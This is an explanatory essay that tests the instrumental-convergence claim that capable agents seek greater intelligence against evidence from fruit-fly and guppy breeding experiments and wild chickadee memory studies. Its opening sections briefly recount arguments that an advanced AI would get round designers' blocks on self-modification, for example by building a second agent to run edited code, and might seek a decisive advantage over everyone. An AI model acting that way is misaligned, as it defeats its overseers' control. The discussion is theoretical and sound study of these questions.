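# Does animal cognition support the claim that capable agents seek greater intelligence?

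## The claim that capable agents seek greater intelligence, and what animals can show about it

Instrumental convergence is a thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal. Writers on the subject list several such means, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and cognitive enhancement, which is an increase in an agent's ability to learn, remember, predict or plan. If the thesis is right about cognitive enhancement, a machine built to play chess would have a reason to make itself more intelligent, whether or not its builders intended that.

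The case for the thesis is largely theoretical, but animals provide independent evidence on part of it. Animal lineages with very different ways of life have gained, kept and lost cognitive abilities, and biologists have measured when the benefits of a larger brain, faster learning or a better memory outweigh the drawbacks.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the claim in the conference paper *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have a drive to improve themselves. Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", rather than urges or feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro argued that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or makes itself learn faster,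 gets "better performance forever", so the change helps with every later action. Omohundro doubted that designers could block self-improvement, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat a locked operating system as a problem to solve, and a system with a built-in aversion to editing its own code might build a second agent to run the edited version.

Omohundro also saw reasons for restraint. A system would deliberate before altering itself, because a careless edit could change its goals. It would have an incentive to remove its own irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

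The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom includes cognitive enhancement among these things because better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, which makes success more likely. The philosopher David Thorstad calls the claim that such things are useful Goal Realization and the prediction that agents will pursue them Goal Pursuit, and one can be true without the other.

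Bostrom spent more words on the limits of this claim than on the claim itself. Which abilities are useful depends on the agent's goals and situation. For example, a clever bookmaker can exploit an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability by offering bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Yet an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs uncorrected, and it saves mental effort. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own and may be indifferent to both. If intelligence takes time, effort, storage or processing, an agent may prefer less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock.

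Agents can also have reasons to remain ignorant. Some may have final goals that include not knowing certain facts. Others may benefit strategically from ignorance, because what an agent knows affects which commitments it can credibly make, what it signals and how others treat it. For example, nobody can extract a secret from a negotiator who never learned it. Bostrom observed that all of these considerations already apply to humans.

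At the other extreme, cognitive enhancement is very valuable to an agent whose final goals are fairly unbounded, so that more success is always possible, and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future to its own preferences. A wide range of ordinary situations falls between this special case and the exceptions, and Bostrom's argument does not establish how often more intelligence is worth what an agent must give up to get it in those situations.

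### The break-even rule

A simple rule from economics covers both the exceptions and the special case. More cognition is worth having while its marginal benefit exceeds its marginal cost:

ΔB > ΔC

Let c be an agent's current cognitive ability and Δc a small addition to it. ΔB is the benefit of that addition, and ΔC is what the agent gives up to acquire and run it, measured in the same unit. For a machine with a goal, the natural unit is progress towards that goal. For an animal it is descendants, though biologists often have to use food or energy instead. Suppose that three successive improvements in a bird's memory would bring in 10, 6 and 3 extra kilojoules of food a day, and that each uses 4 kilojoules a day. The bird does best with two improvements. Let c* be the level at which ΔB has fallen to equal ΔC. Past c*, more intelligence leaves the animal worse off, however capable it already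 is.

Bostrom's cases fit the rule. Expert advice lowers ΔB, because the agent's own reasoning adds little to what the expert supplies. Storage and processing raise ΔC. ΔB is negative where ignorance is an advantage. For an agent that could become the first superintelligence, ΔB is so large that hardly any ΔC would outweigh it. Much of the disagreement about whether capable agents will seek greater intelligence is therefore about where c* lies for them.

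Biologists reason about brains in much the same way. The experimental paper *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (2014) proposes that vertebrate brain sizes differ because the best balance between energy costs and cognitive benefits differs between animals. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) also points to costs, arguing that larger brains generally improve sensing, movement and cognition, but that these benefits alone cannot explain why brain size rose over evolutionary time in some classes of vertebrates and not in others.

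Brain tissue needs nearly ten times as much energy per unit of weight as many other tissues, and an animal cannot temporarily reduce that supply when food is short, according to *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017). The ecologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, separates the constitutive costs of building and maintaining neural tissue, which arise whether or not an animal uses a skill, from induced costs such as the energy of firing neurons. Dornhaus adds that some of the most important costs may not be physiological, such as the foraging time an animal loses while gathering information and the mistakes it makes before it has learned.

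Benefits vary just as much. The reed warbler, a small bird that cuckoos parasitise, can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by extremely subtle differences, yet it will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. Dornhaus suggests that egg recognition probably works so well that warblers rarely need to recognise chicks. Chick recognition would bring a small ΔB because egg recognition already provides most of the benefit, much as expert advice does in Bostrom's exception.

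Whether learning benefits an animal also depends on its environment. Some solitary bees of the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus and find its flowers by inborn rules, with few errors and no time lost. Bumblebees have to learn what a flower is and how to open each kind, which is slow, but they can live in many more places. Dornhaus expects learning to evolve only where the best behaviour changes over evolutionary time but an animal can still predict it somewhat from what it senses. If nothing changes, inborn rules are more efficient. If the cues are too unreliable, an animal may do better by choosing at random.

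### Selection and seeking

Descendants are the unit for animals because of how natural selection works. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) sets out three conditions for a cognitive trait to evolve by selection. Individuals must differ in the trait, their offspring must inherit some of the difference, and the difference must affect fitness, which is an individual's contribution of descendants to later generations. Where these conditions hold, variants that leave more descendants become more common. Selection follows no plan and does not favor cleverness as such. Dornhaus writes that "evolution does not promote open-ended increases in intelligence", or in any other trait.

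Selection spreads a trait because animals that have it leave more descendants, while seeking is an individual's own action to obtain something. Hares have long legs because their longer-legged ancestors escaped foxes more often, which didn't require any hare to want long legs. A good memory can evolve in the same way. Most of the animal evidence is about selection. It can show whether an ability helped animals leave more descendants, which is relevant to Bostrom's claim that cognitive enhancement is widely useful. It cannot show directly that any animal tried to become more intelligent, or that a machine would.

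A further gap between the evidence and the thesis is that instrumental convergence is about agents with different final goals, whereas natural selection favors traits that leave more descendants in every species. Animals differ in their ways of life, such as drinking nectar, hunting, storing seeds or filtering seawater. This variety is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a variety of goals.

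The other gap, which Omohundro pointed out, is foresight. Markets and natural selection act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, while a machine that examined its own design could also consider weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. An agent that plans could also accept a loss today for an ability that becomes useful years later, whereas selection works against a variant that lowers fitness now, whatever it might lead to. So a species that stays at a modest level of cognition is only weak evidence about what a far-sighted agent would choose. However, a planner can also foresee the burdens of an ability, and it has no reason to take them on if it foresees no use for the ability.

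### How biologists measure cognition

Most researchers on animal behaviour define cognition as the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. They cannot observe it directly, so they rely on brain size, neuron counts or test performance, all of which are flawed measures.

Brain size is the oldest measure and the easiest to collect. Because large animals tend to have large brains, researchers often use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with what they would expect for its body. One version is the encephalization quotient:

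EQ = E / (0.12 × P^0.667)

E is the mass of the animal's brain and P is the mass of its body, both in grams. The expression in brackets is the brain mass expected from the general trend across mammals. This is about 12 grams for a one-kilogram animal, so one with a 24-gram brain has an EQ of 2.

A high EQ does not reliably predict good performance. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 421 primates of 41 species. Each animal watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups, then had to choose the right cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains in absolute terms scored higher, and the correlation was stronger among the 11 species with at least ten tested animals. EQ did not predict scores in either sample.

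Logan, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Brain Size*, argue more broadly against using whole-brain size as a measure of intelligence. The practice assumes, among other things, that larger brains have proportionately more neurons, that all brain regions grow in step and that cognition increases linearly with size. The evidence contradicts several of these assumptions. A one-gram brain built like a parrot's would have about twice as many neurons as one built like those of rodents and their relatives, and about 58% more than one built like a primate's. Differences in whole-brain size among mammals mostly reflect the neocortex, the outer layer of the forebrain, and hide differences in other regions that may matter as much. Learning can also improve without a gross change in the brain's size or shape, as it did on certain tasks in mice given the human version of FOXP2, a gene with a role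 in language. The size measurements themselves can also be misleading, because researchers often estimate brain volume from the inside of the skull, and in whales and dolphins blood vessels and other tissue may fill between 8% and 65% of that space.

Neuron counts avoid some of these problems, and Logan and colleagues regard neurons and their connections as the basic computing units of any nervous system. But researchers still dispute how well neuron counts measure cognition. In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed from estimated neuron counts that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, defend their earlier rebuttal of her proposal against a later critique. They point out that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a high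 count in a very large animal needs no special cognitive explanation. Some fishes and reptiles with small brains also match birds and mammals in particular abilities.

Performance tests come closest to measuring intelligence directly, but a score can also reflect hunger, motivation, past experience or an ability that the experimenter did not mean to test. In the cup experiment, larger-brained species did better even with no delay, when memory should hardly matter, and van Schaik and colleagues concluded that the task also measures attention. Records from the wild can mislead too. Logan and colleagues describe an attempt to count the feeding innovations of New Caledonian crows, in which many of the supposed innovations turned out to be ordinary behaviour that was new only to the observers.

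A deeper difficulty is that cognition may not be one quantity. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, reject the idea that animal minds form a ladder with primates at the top. One of their examples is *Heliconius* butterflies, which have greatly enlarged mushroom bodies, the insect brain's centres for learning and memory. They have better long-term visual memory than related species but are no better at learning smells. The break-even rule therefore simplifies by treating cognition as a single quantity, c. In most animal cases the question is whether more of one particular ability was worthwhile.

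### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers compare species to find features of diet, climate or social life that go with larger brains or better test scores, while allowing for similarities between close relatives. These comparisons cover long stretches of evolution and many ways of life, but they yield correlations, and researchers must infer past environments from present ones. Species that eat nutritious food, for instance, tend to have both larger brains and larger groups, so a link between brain size and group size may be due to diet. Cause can also run in either direction. A large brain may help an animal avoid predators, or an animal with few predators may have energy to spare for a large brain.

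Artificial selection experiments give firmer evidence of cause. Researchers breed over generations from the individuals that score highest or lowest on a chosen trait, then look at what else has changed. If the lines diverge, the trait is at least partly heritable, and any loss in growth, fertility or lifespan suggests a trade-off with the improvement. But these experiments don't take place in nature, and Cauchoix and Chaine note that nobody knows how useful the same traits would be there.

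Researchers can address that weakness by testing many wild animals of one species, then recording which survive and how many young they raise. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies that tested animals first and measured fitness afterwards, most of them on free-living animals. The studies covered 26 species. Of the 211 relationships they reported between a cognitive score and a measure of fitness, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Better performers had higher fitness in 48 and lower fitness in 14.

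Taken at face value, these results count against the idea that more cognition is generally an advantage, and the positive findings may be inflated. Larger studies were less likely to report a significant link, and 43 of the 62 significant results came with some restriction, such as holding for only one sex or under certain conditions. However, a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect. No study counted all the young an animal produced in its lifetime. The closest measures counted the young that reached independence in a single year, which is a poor guide to the lifetime total for a long-lived bird.

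The break-even rule suggests another reading. If past selection has already brought a population close to c*, ΔB and ΔC are nearly equal there, so animals slightly above or below the average should do about equally well. We would then expect mostly neutral results even where cognition is valuable. Poor measurement would produce the same pattern, and it is hard to distinguish the two explanations from tracking alone. Cases in which the costs or benefits change sharply are more informative. This can happen when an experimenter breeds for the trait or when one population faces a harder winter than another.

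## Fruit flies and guppies bred for better cognition

In the main breeding experiments on cognition, biologists selected fruit flies for better learning and guppies, which are small tropical fish, for larger brains. The results bear on why animals do not already learn better if better learning is useful. Kawecki considers two answers in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of a decade of fly experiments. Learning may already be so finely tuned that genetic improvements hardly ever arise. Or most species may have the genetic variation needed to learn better, but natural selection does not favor it because the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits. Breeding can help distinguish between these answers because a population without the variation will not respond to selection.

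### When learning beats a fixed preference

An insect looking for a place to lay its eggs can follow an inborn preference or go by what it has found out. It is tempting to say that learning wins whenever the world changes. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that this is too simple, because some kinds of change make learning less useful. A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the best fixed choice is right, q the chance that experience points to the right choice, b the payoff from choosing rightly and k the cost of learning, in the same unit as b. A wrong choice earns nothing. An animal with a fixed preference can then expect pb, and one that learns can expect qb − k. Learning is better when

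qb − k > pb

or, rearranged, when k < (q − p)b. This is the break-even rule again, with (q − p)b as the benefit of learning and k as its cost.

Suppose p is 0.7, q is 0.9 and b is 10. The fixed preference gets 7 units on average. If learning uses up 1 unit, the learner gets 9 − 1 = 8 and does better. If learning uses up 3 units, the learner gets 6 and does worse, although it still makes the right choice more often. The two strategies do equally well when learning uses up 2 units.

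If the best choice differs from one generation to the next, no inborn preference stays right for long, so p falls and learning becomes more advantageous. If the best choice changes within an animal's life, soon after the animal has learned it, experience becomes a poor guide and q falls too. If q fell to 0.7, any disadvantage of learning, however small, would make it worse than relying on the inborn preference. Dornhaus's conditions for learning to evolve amount to a low p and a high q.

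In 2009, Stephens and Aimee Dunlap tested the argument on replicate populations of fruit flies over 30 generations. They separately varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best choice was across generations. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, so a changing environment does not by itself favour more cognition.

### Fifty-one generations of selection for learning

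The longest fly experiment began with about 2,000 *Drosophila melanogaster* caught in Basel. Mery and his doctoral supervisor, Kawecki, divided the flies' descendants into eight selected and eight control populations and followed them for 51 generations (Mery, 2003, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, doctoral thesis).

In each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple jelly, where the females could lay eggs. For the first three hours, one of the dishes given to the selected populations contained quinine. Flies dislike its bitter taste and laid less than 2% of their eggs there. Mery and Kawecki then put in fresh dishes without quinine, and replaced them again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the final three hours on the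 fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit had been bitter and still avoided it therefore left more offspring. The control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

The bitter fruit was pineapple in one generation and orange in the next. A fixed preference for either fruit was therefore right only half the time, so the model's p was 0.5, while the quinine was a completely reliable guide. These conditions were about as favourable to learning as an experiment could make them.

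Unlike animals in ordinary artificial selection, these flies could leave more offspring without learning better, for example by laying more eggs on both fruits. If better learners had laid sufficiently fewer eggs, better learning would not have spread. The experiment therefore resembles natural selection more closely, although the experimenters still chose the conditions.

At the start, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently placed more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 generations. In generation 27, an accidental insecticide poisoning wiped out one selected and one control population and interrupted selection for several generations. Progress was slower afterwards, probably because the survivors had less genetic variation.

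Mery and Kawecki then trained flies in 45-minute sessions with a bitter fruit and tested their preferences straight afterwards. The selected flies changed their preference after one session. Control flies needed three sessions to learn to avoid pineapple and five to learn to avoid orange, but after seven sessions they did as well as the selected flies. Selection had made the flies learn faster without raising the level they could eventually reach. The selected flies also remembered for longer. After equal training, they still avoided the formerly bitter fruit three hours later, whereas the controls showed no detectable effect after two. The selected flies were no more sensitive to the smell of weak juice, and without training they had the same preferences as the controls, so sharper senses are an unlikely explanation.

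The selected flies learned better with apple and tomato as well as with orange and pineapple, although their ancestors had never encountered apple or tomato in the experiment. In a more demanding test that Kawecki reports, flies smelled one odour while a machine shook them violently, then a second odour without shaking. Given a choice between two arms of a maze, the selected flies were better at avoiding the odour that had come with the shaking. They also remembered it better a day later, although selection had required them to remember for only about six hours. Unlike the *Heliconius* butterflies, which improved at one kind of memory but not another, these flies gained a fairly general ability to learn better from unpleasant experiences, even though they had been selected on one narrow task.

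Mery estimated that by generation 23, better learning would have given the selected flies a 15% fitness advantage over the controls under the same regime, other things being equal. That is large by the standards of natural selection, and it came from variation already present among the flies of one Swiss city.

Other insects have responded to selection as quickly. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of other insects. Researchers trained females to find pupae on a yellow or blue background, and a day later bred only from those that chose that colour again. All four selected lines learned better within ten generations.

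However, selection does not always improve learning. Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, selected flies for their ability to avoid an odour paired with shaking. After 17 or 18 rounds, the selected lines did slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Kawecki's first answer, a lack of suitable variation, may therefore still hold for some tasks. It does not hold for the fruit task, so the next step there is to examine the second answer, that the disadvantages of better learning outweigh its benefits.

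### What the better learners lost

The clearest disadvantage appeared in the larvae. In nature, flies lay many eggs in small patches of rotting fruit, where the larvae compete for food that soon runs out. To measure how well the larvae competed, Mery and Kawecki put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a small vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain with white eyes. Eye colour let them count the survivors from each group. Each vial contained 125, 50 or 25 milligrams of yeast.

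With plenty of yeast, about 70% of the larvae survived to adulthood whichever population they came from. When yeast was scarce, the descendants of the good learners did clearly worse. Kawecki reports that flies from the control populations made up about 80% of the survivors when raised with white-eyed flies, while flies from the selected populations made up only about 55%.

Inbreeding could have produced the same weakness, because selection reduces the number of parents. Mery and Kawecki therefore crossed the selected populations with one another, which should have restored the flies' vigour if inbreeding had weakened them. The crossed larvae competed just as badly. The most likely remaining explanation is that some of the gene variants that improved learning also harmed the larvae, although nobody has shown how. According to the thesis, harmful variants close to the useful ones on the chromosomes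 may also have contributed. The larvae were harmed whether or not they ever learned anything, so this was a constitutive cost in Dornhaus's sense.

A second drawback came from using the ability. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained flies every day for 24 days, using quinine to make pineapple bitter one day and orange the next, and gave them little to eat overnight. They kept other flies from the same populations on the same schedule without quinine. From about the twelfth day, the selected flies that were trained laid progressively fewer eggs than their untrained relatives. Training made no difference to egg laying in the unselected populations, which learned nothing detectable from this schedule. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that quinine or the stress of handling had harmed the flies.

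The flies may have spent energy on processing and storing information. Mery and Kawecki also suggest that the females accumulated conflicting memories and had trouble deciding where to lay eggs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, the k in the model grows with the number of lessons. Rapid change within a lifetime therefore makes learning less advantageous in two ways, because it makes earlier experience less reliable and requires more lessons, which raises k.

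The third trait to decline was longevity. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that populations selected for better learning lived on average 15% shorter lives than unselected ones. They also tested flies selected for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than their own controls, but the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is less likely to be an accident of one set of populations. Its importance outside the laboratory is doubtful, though, because wild flies, as Kawecki points out, hardly ever live long enough to show signs of ageing.

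The competition among larvae is a different matter, because hunger is common in nature, and this trade-off runs in both directions as well. Kolss and Kawecki raised some of their flies on food diluted to a quarter of its normal strength and bred only from those that became adults within 14 days. After 14 rounds of this selection, more of the flies' offspring survived on poor food and they developed faster. They had also become worse learners. Their score on the shaking test was about 0.15, against 0.22 in populations that had not adapted to poor food, a loss of about 30%. (A score of 0 means no learning and a score of 1 means that every fly chose correctly.)

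Poor food can stunt a fly's brain directly, so the flies' poorer learning might not have been an evolved change. To guard against this, Kolss and Kawecki selected on poor food only in every other generation and suspended selection for two generations before the test. The flies could still smell the odours, which they avoided somewhat more strongly than the other flies did. These populations lost some of their learning ability because selection favoured something else that conflicted with it, not because poor learning was itself an advantage.

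The flies bred for better learning did worse than the controls on only some traits, and the disadvantage that probably matters most in nature appeared only when food was short. Under good conditions, they developed as fast and survived to adulthood as often as the controls, and young females laid as many eggs. Two further experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitic wasps.

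### Learning where the best choice never changes

One of Mery's results seems to contradict the model. In a further experiment, the right fruit was the same in every generation, yet the flies evolved better learning. A fixed preference could in principle have been right every time, so p was 1. Under the model, learning then offers no advantage and should not evolve if it reduces fitness.

The value of p probably depends on the preference an animal has, which may be far from the best one available. In separate tests, the flies started out laying about 57% of their eggs on orange and 40% on pineapple. A population that needed to choose pineapple therefore started with a poorly suited inborn preference. A fly that learned could correct this preference within a few hours, whereas selection needed many generations, and in the meantime the benefits of learning outweighed its drawbacks.

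Learning also changed how fast the inborn preference evolved, slowing it when orange was the right choice and speeding it up when pineapple was. Compared with flies that had no quinine to learn from, flies that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange in the first case and a stronger one for pineapple in the second. To explain this, Kawecki proposes that learning helps most when an animal has no strong preference. If most flies already lean towards the right fruit, learning lets the less suited ones catch up, which leaves smaller differences for selection to act on. If most lean the wrong way, the few with a milder bias try the other fruit and discover that it is better, so learning increases their advantage. Kawecki calls this a hypothesis and does not rule out other explanations.

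An ability that is very useful while inborn behaviour is badly matched to the environment may be of little use once selection has corrected the mismatch. A species with a settled way of life would then have less use for learning than it did when that way of life was new.

### Guppies bred for large and small brains

The fly experiments selected for learning, whereas Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size, with three replicate populations in each direction (*The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, 2013). After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9% bigger for their size than the small-brained fish.

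The first learning test was about number. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of each female's tank and a card with four at the other, and provided food only beside the card with the number she was being trained on. During training, the two symbols were larger than the four, so that their total area was the same. The researchers then tested her with no food present and recorded which way she swam first. All the symbols in the test were the same size, so a fish that had learned only to swim towards larger symbols could not use size to choose. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained ones.

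Large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and their first broods were about 19% smaller. The smaller gut fits the expensive brain hypothesis, the view that a larger brain evolves only where an animal can fuel it by taking in more energy or using less elsewhere. But the smaller gut also had a drawback. In a later study of the same lines, large-brained females ate as readily as small-brained ones, digested their food no more efficiently, and grew more slowly for the first ten weeks of life.

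Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the number test had measured cognition. According to the reply, they mostly argued that large-brained fish might have scored higher without being better at learning. Small-brained fish might have fed less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, because their brains need more energy, or might have been born with a preference for four symbols. Their larger brains might also have made visual cues more noticeable, while small-brained fish relied more on smell.

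Kotrschal and colleagues answered that all the fish ate every day, since their only food came from the training sessions. In a separate test with unfamiliar pellets, large- and small-brained females were about equally willing to eat. Untrained fish from the same populations showed no preference for either number related to brain size. The brain regions that process vision were not proportionally larger in the large-brained fish, so the researchers saw no reason to expect those fish to rely more on sight and less on smell.

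The untrained fish are the most convincing part of this reply, because they came from the same replicate populations and should have shown any difference in inborn preference. The evidence on hunger is weaker, because the pellet test involved only 24 fish, and eating every day does not show how keenly a fish searched or how often she looked at both cards. These doubts matter less because the conclusion does not rest on one test.

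The same team soon tried a second test. Male guppies had shown little motivation to work for food, so the researchers put a female at the end of a maze, and large-brained males learned the route faster. Because the sex, reward and task all differed from those in the first test, hunger or a liking for four symbols is unlikely to explain both results. The results do not establish the later claim by Kotrschal and colleagues that brain size is a good measure of cognitive ability in general. Comparing lines bred within one species avoids many of the problems that Logan and colleagues found in comparisons between species, but for the same reason it provides little evidence about differences in intelligence between species such as parrots and rats.

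Later tests of larger-brained guppies gave mixed results. In one experiment, large-brained and small-brained guppies were equally able to recognise a familiar companion. In a 2020 test of serial reversal learning, researchers repeatedly switched which of two options brought a reward. Large-brained fish learned and remembered better, but they were no more likely to pick up the rule that lets some animals switch as soon as a reward fails to appear. A 9% difference in brain size seems to have improved abilities guppies already had, without giving them a new way to solve the problem.

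In 2023 Zegni Triki and colleagues tested male guppies from lines bred for a large or small telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Males from the large-telencephalon lines did better on tests of flexibility, self-control and working memory, but not on a simple conditioning task.

The survival benefit of a larger brain depends on a guppy's sex. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous but tells them how great the threat is. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues showed guppies a model predator and found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting it than small-brained females, while brain size made no difference among males. In a harsher trial, large- and small-brained guppies shared artificial streams with live pike cichlids, which hunt them in the wild. Over five months, survival was 13.5% higher among large-brained females than among small-brained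 ones. Large-brained males had no detectable advantage, but they were also more colourful, which may have made them easier for the predators to find and would have cancelled any benefit of a better brain.

The same increase in brain size can benefit female guppies but not males in the same stream. Even for females, the experiment does not show whether a higher chance of survival makes up for slower growth and a smaller first brood. Nobody has added up these effects over a guppy's whole life in the wild.

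The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who had proposed in the 1990s that smaller guts made larger brains possible in human ancestors, told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". Larger brains may have different drawbacks in other species, and she wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice. The flies partly support her caution, since their drawbacks were weaker competition as larvae and shorter lives. They also suggest that drawbacks of some kind are not limited to fish.

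### Why the capacity was unused

Within about 20 generations, well under a year of breeding, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. Their ancestors already carried the variation this required, and natural selection had had far longer to act on it. A lack of useful variants therefore cannot explain why wild flies learned so slowly, at least on tasks like this one.

The poor performance of good learners' larvae when food is scarce can explain this. In the selection experiment, 250 eggs at a time went into a bottle with enough food for all the larvae, a density that Mery describes as low. The experiment therefore selected for good learning without exposing the larvae to the hunger under which they would have done badly. On a crowded piece of fruit, a 15% advantage in choosing where to lay is worth little to a fly whose larvae then lose out to their neighbours on the scale seen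 in the vials with scarce yeast. The two figures come from different tests and can't simply be subtracted, but the loss is large enough to outweigh the gain wherever food is often short.

Better learning may also be rare partly because it brings little benefit in the wild. In the cage, one fruit was always bitter and taste was a reliable cue, while a wild fly may seldom face a choice where memory would serve it much better than its inborn preferences. Kawecki notes that experiments have rarely shown that learning improves fitness in natural conditions. If the benefit is small, even a modest drawback will keep the ability rare. That possibility deserves weight because the drawbacks are not equally severe everywhere. In 2019, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues looked for drawbacks of fast learning in *Nasonia* wasps and found only modest trade-offs.

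In either case, the wild populations had evolved less cognitive ability than they could have, as the break-even rule predicts if c* is well below the limit of their genetic potential. This also agrees with the mostly neutral results of the 45 studies that tracked individual animals. The flies got better at learning when an experimenter made learning advantageous and kept food plentiful, and other flies got worse when food became poor.

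## Wild chickadees that live by remembering stored food

The fly and guppy experiments did not show how much animals in the wild benefit from better learning or memory. The strongest evidence that they can benefit comes from the mountain chickadee, a small songbird that stays in the mountains of western North America all year. Each autumn a chickadee hides tens of thousands of seeds and other food items in separate places across its home range. Scattering the food probably limits theft, but the bird has to find it again in winter, when snow covers other food and the cold increases the energy it needs.

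The birds find their stored food partly by memory. Black-capped chickadees, a closely related species, recover less of their stored food if researchers damage the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places. Habits also help. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* describes captive chickadees that each favoured particular parts of an arena, which reduced the number of hiding places they had to remember.

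Vladimir Pravosudov's group at the University of Nevada, Reno, has studied these birds for many years. Its central prediction is that better memory helps more where winters are harsher, because the birds depend more on stored food. Winters are harsher at higher altitudes, so ΔB in the break-even rule should rise with altitude.

### High and low on the same mountains

*Climate-Related Variation in Spatial Memory and Hippocampal Morphology in Food-Caching Chickadees* (Freas, 2013), a master's thesis from the group, reports a test of this prediction in the Sierra Nevada. The researchers caught 48 young chickadees in the autumn of 2010, before the birds' first winter. Twenty came from 2,400 metres above sea level, 20 from a site at 1,800 metres only ten kilometres away, and eight from 1,200 metres. The researchers examined the brains of eight birds from each altitude and tested the other 24 in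 captivity.

The testing room had 110 small holes. A bird found a waxworm in one of them, pecked at it for a few seconds and then had to leave. When it returned 20 minutes later, a knotted string covered each hole. Birds from an altitude of 2,400 metres checked fewer holes before finding the worm than birds from 1,800 metres. In a longer test, the worm was in the same hole in every trial. The lower-altitude birds did worse in the first three trials and caught up in the fourth. After a two-week break they had become worse again, but the higher-altitude birds had not.

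The birds from 2,400 metres also had almost twice as many neurons in the hippocampus as those from 1,800 metres. Their forebrains were no larger overall, so the difference was specific to the hippocampus, which matters for finding stored food.

The birds had not yet lived through a winter, so neither winter experience nor winter deaths can explain these results, though conditions in the nest might. However, black-capped chickadees from harsh and mild climates differed in how many hippocampal neurons they had even after growing up in the same laboratory, and later genetic work on mountain chickadees found that their performance on memory tests is highly heritable.

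Earlier comparisons between species that store food and species that do not gave less clear results. Cauchoix and Chaine note that the storing species did not always have better spatial memory, and *Adding the neuro to cognition*, a review of this research, also calls the behavioural evidence equivocal.

### Memory, survival and lifespan

To find out whether memory affects survival, the researchers had to test birds in the forest and follow them afterwards. They fitted chickadees with electronic leg tags and hung square frames of eight feeders. Each feeder identifies any tagged bird that lands on it but opens only for birds assigned to it. A bird's score is the number of wrong feeders it visits before reaching the right one, averaged over many trials. A bird that searched at random without revisiting any feeder would make between zero and seven errors, or 3.5 on average. The score over the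 first 20 trials mainly measures learning, while the score over four days also reflects memory.

The researchers then assign each bird to a different feeder and repeat the test. This second stage measures reversal learning, a common test of flexibility because the bird has to stop relying on what it learned before. Each bird gets one seed per trial however many errors it makes, so the experiment itself does not deprive poor learners of food.

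Sonnenberg's doctoral thesis, *The causes and consequences of complex behavioral trait variation* (2024), includes the group's first survival study, published in 2019. It followed 62 chickadees through their first winter in 2016–17, when the area had its deepest snow in almost 100 years. The 37 birds still present the following season had made fewer errors on average than the 25 that had disappeared. The gap, measured as Glass's Δ (the difference between two group averages divided by one group's standard deviation, a measure of spread), was 0.88 for the first 20 trials and 0.6 for the whole task. If scores in both groups followed similar bell curves, a Δ of 0.88 would mean the average survivor did better than about four in five of the birds that disappeared.

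Two further comparisons support the result. Adults made fewer errors than first-year birds (Δ = 1.06), but birds tested in two successive winters did not improve, so practice probably doesn't explain the adults' better scores. A more plausible explanation is that many poor performers died in their first winter.

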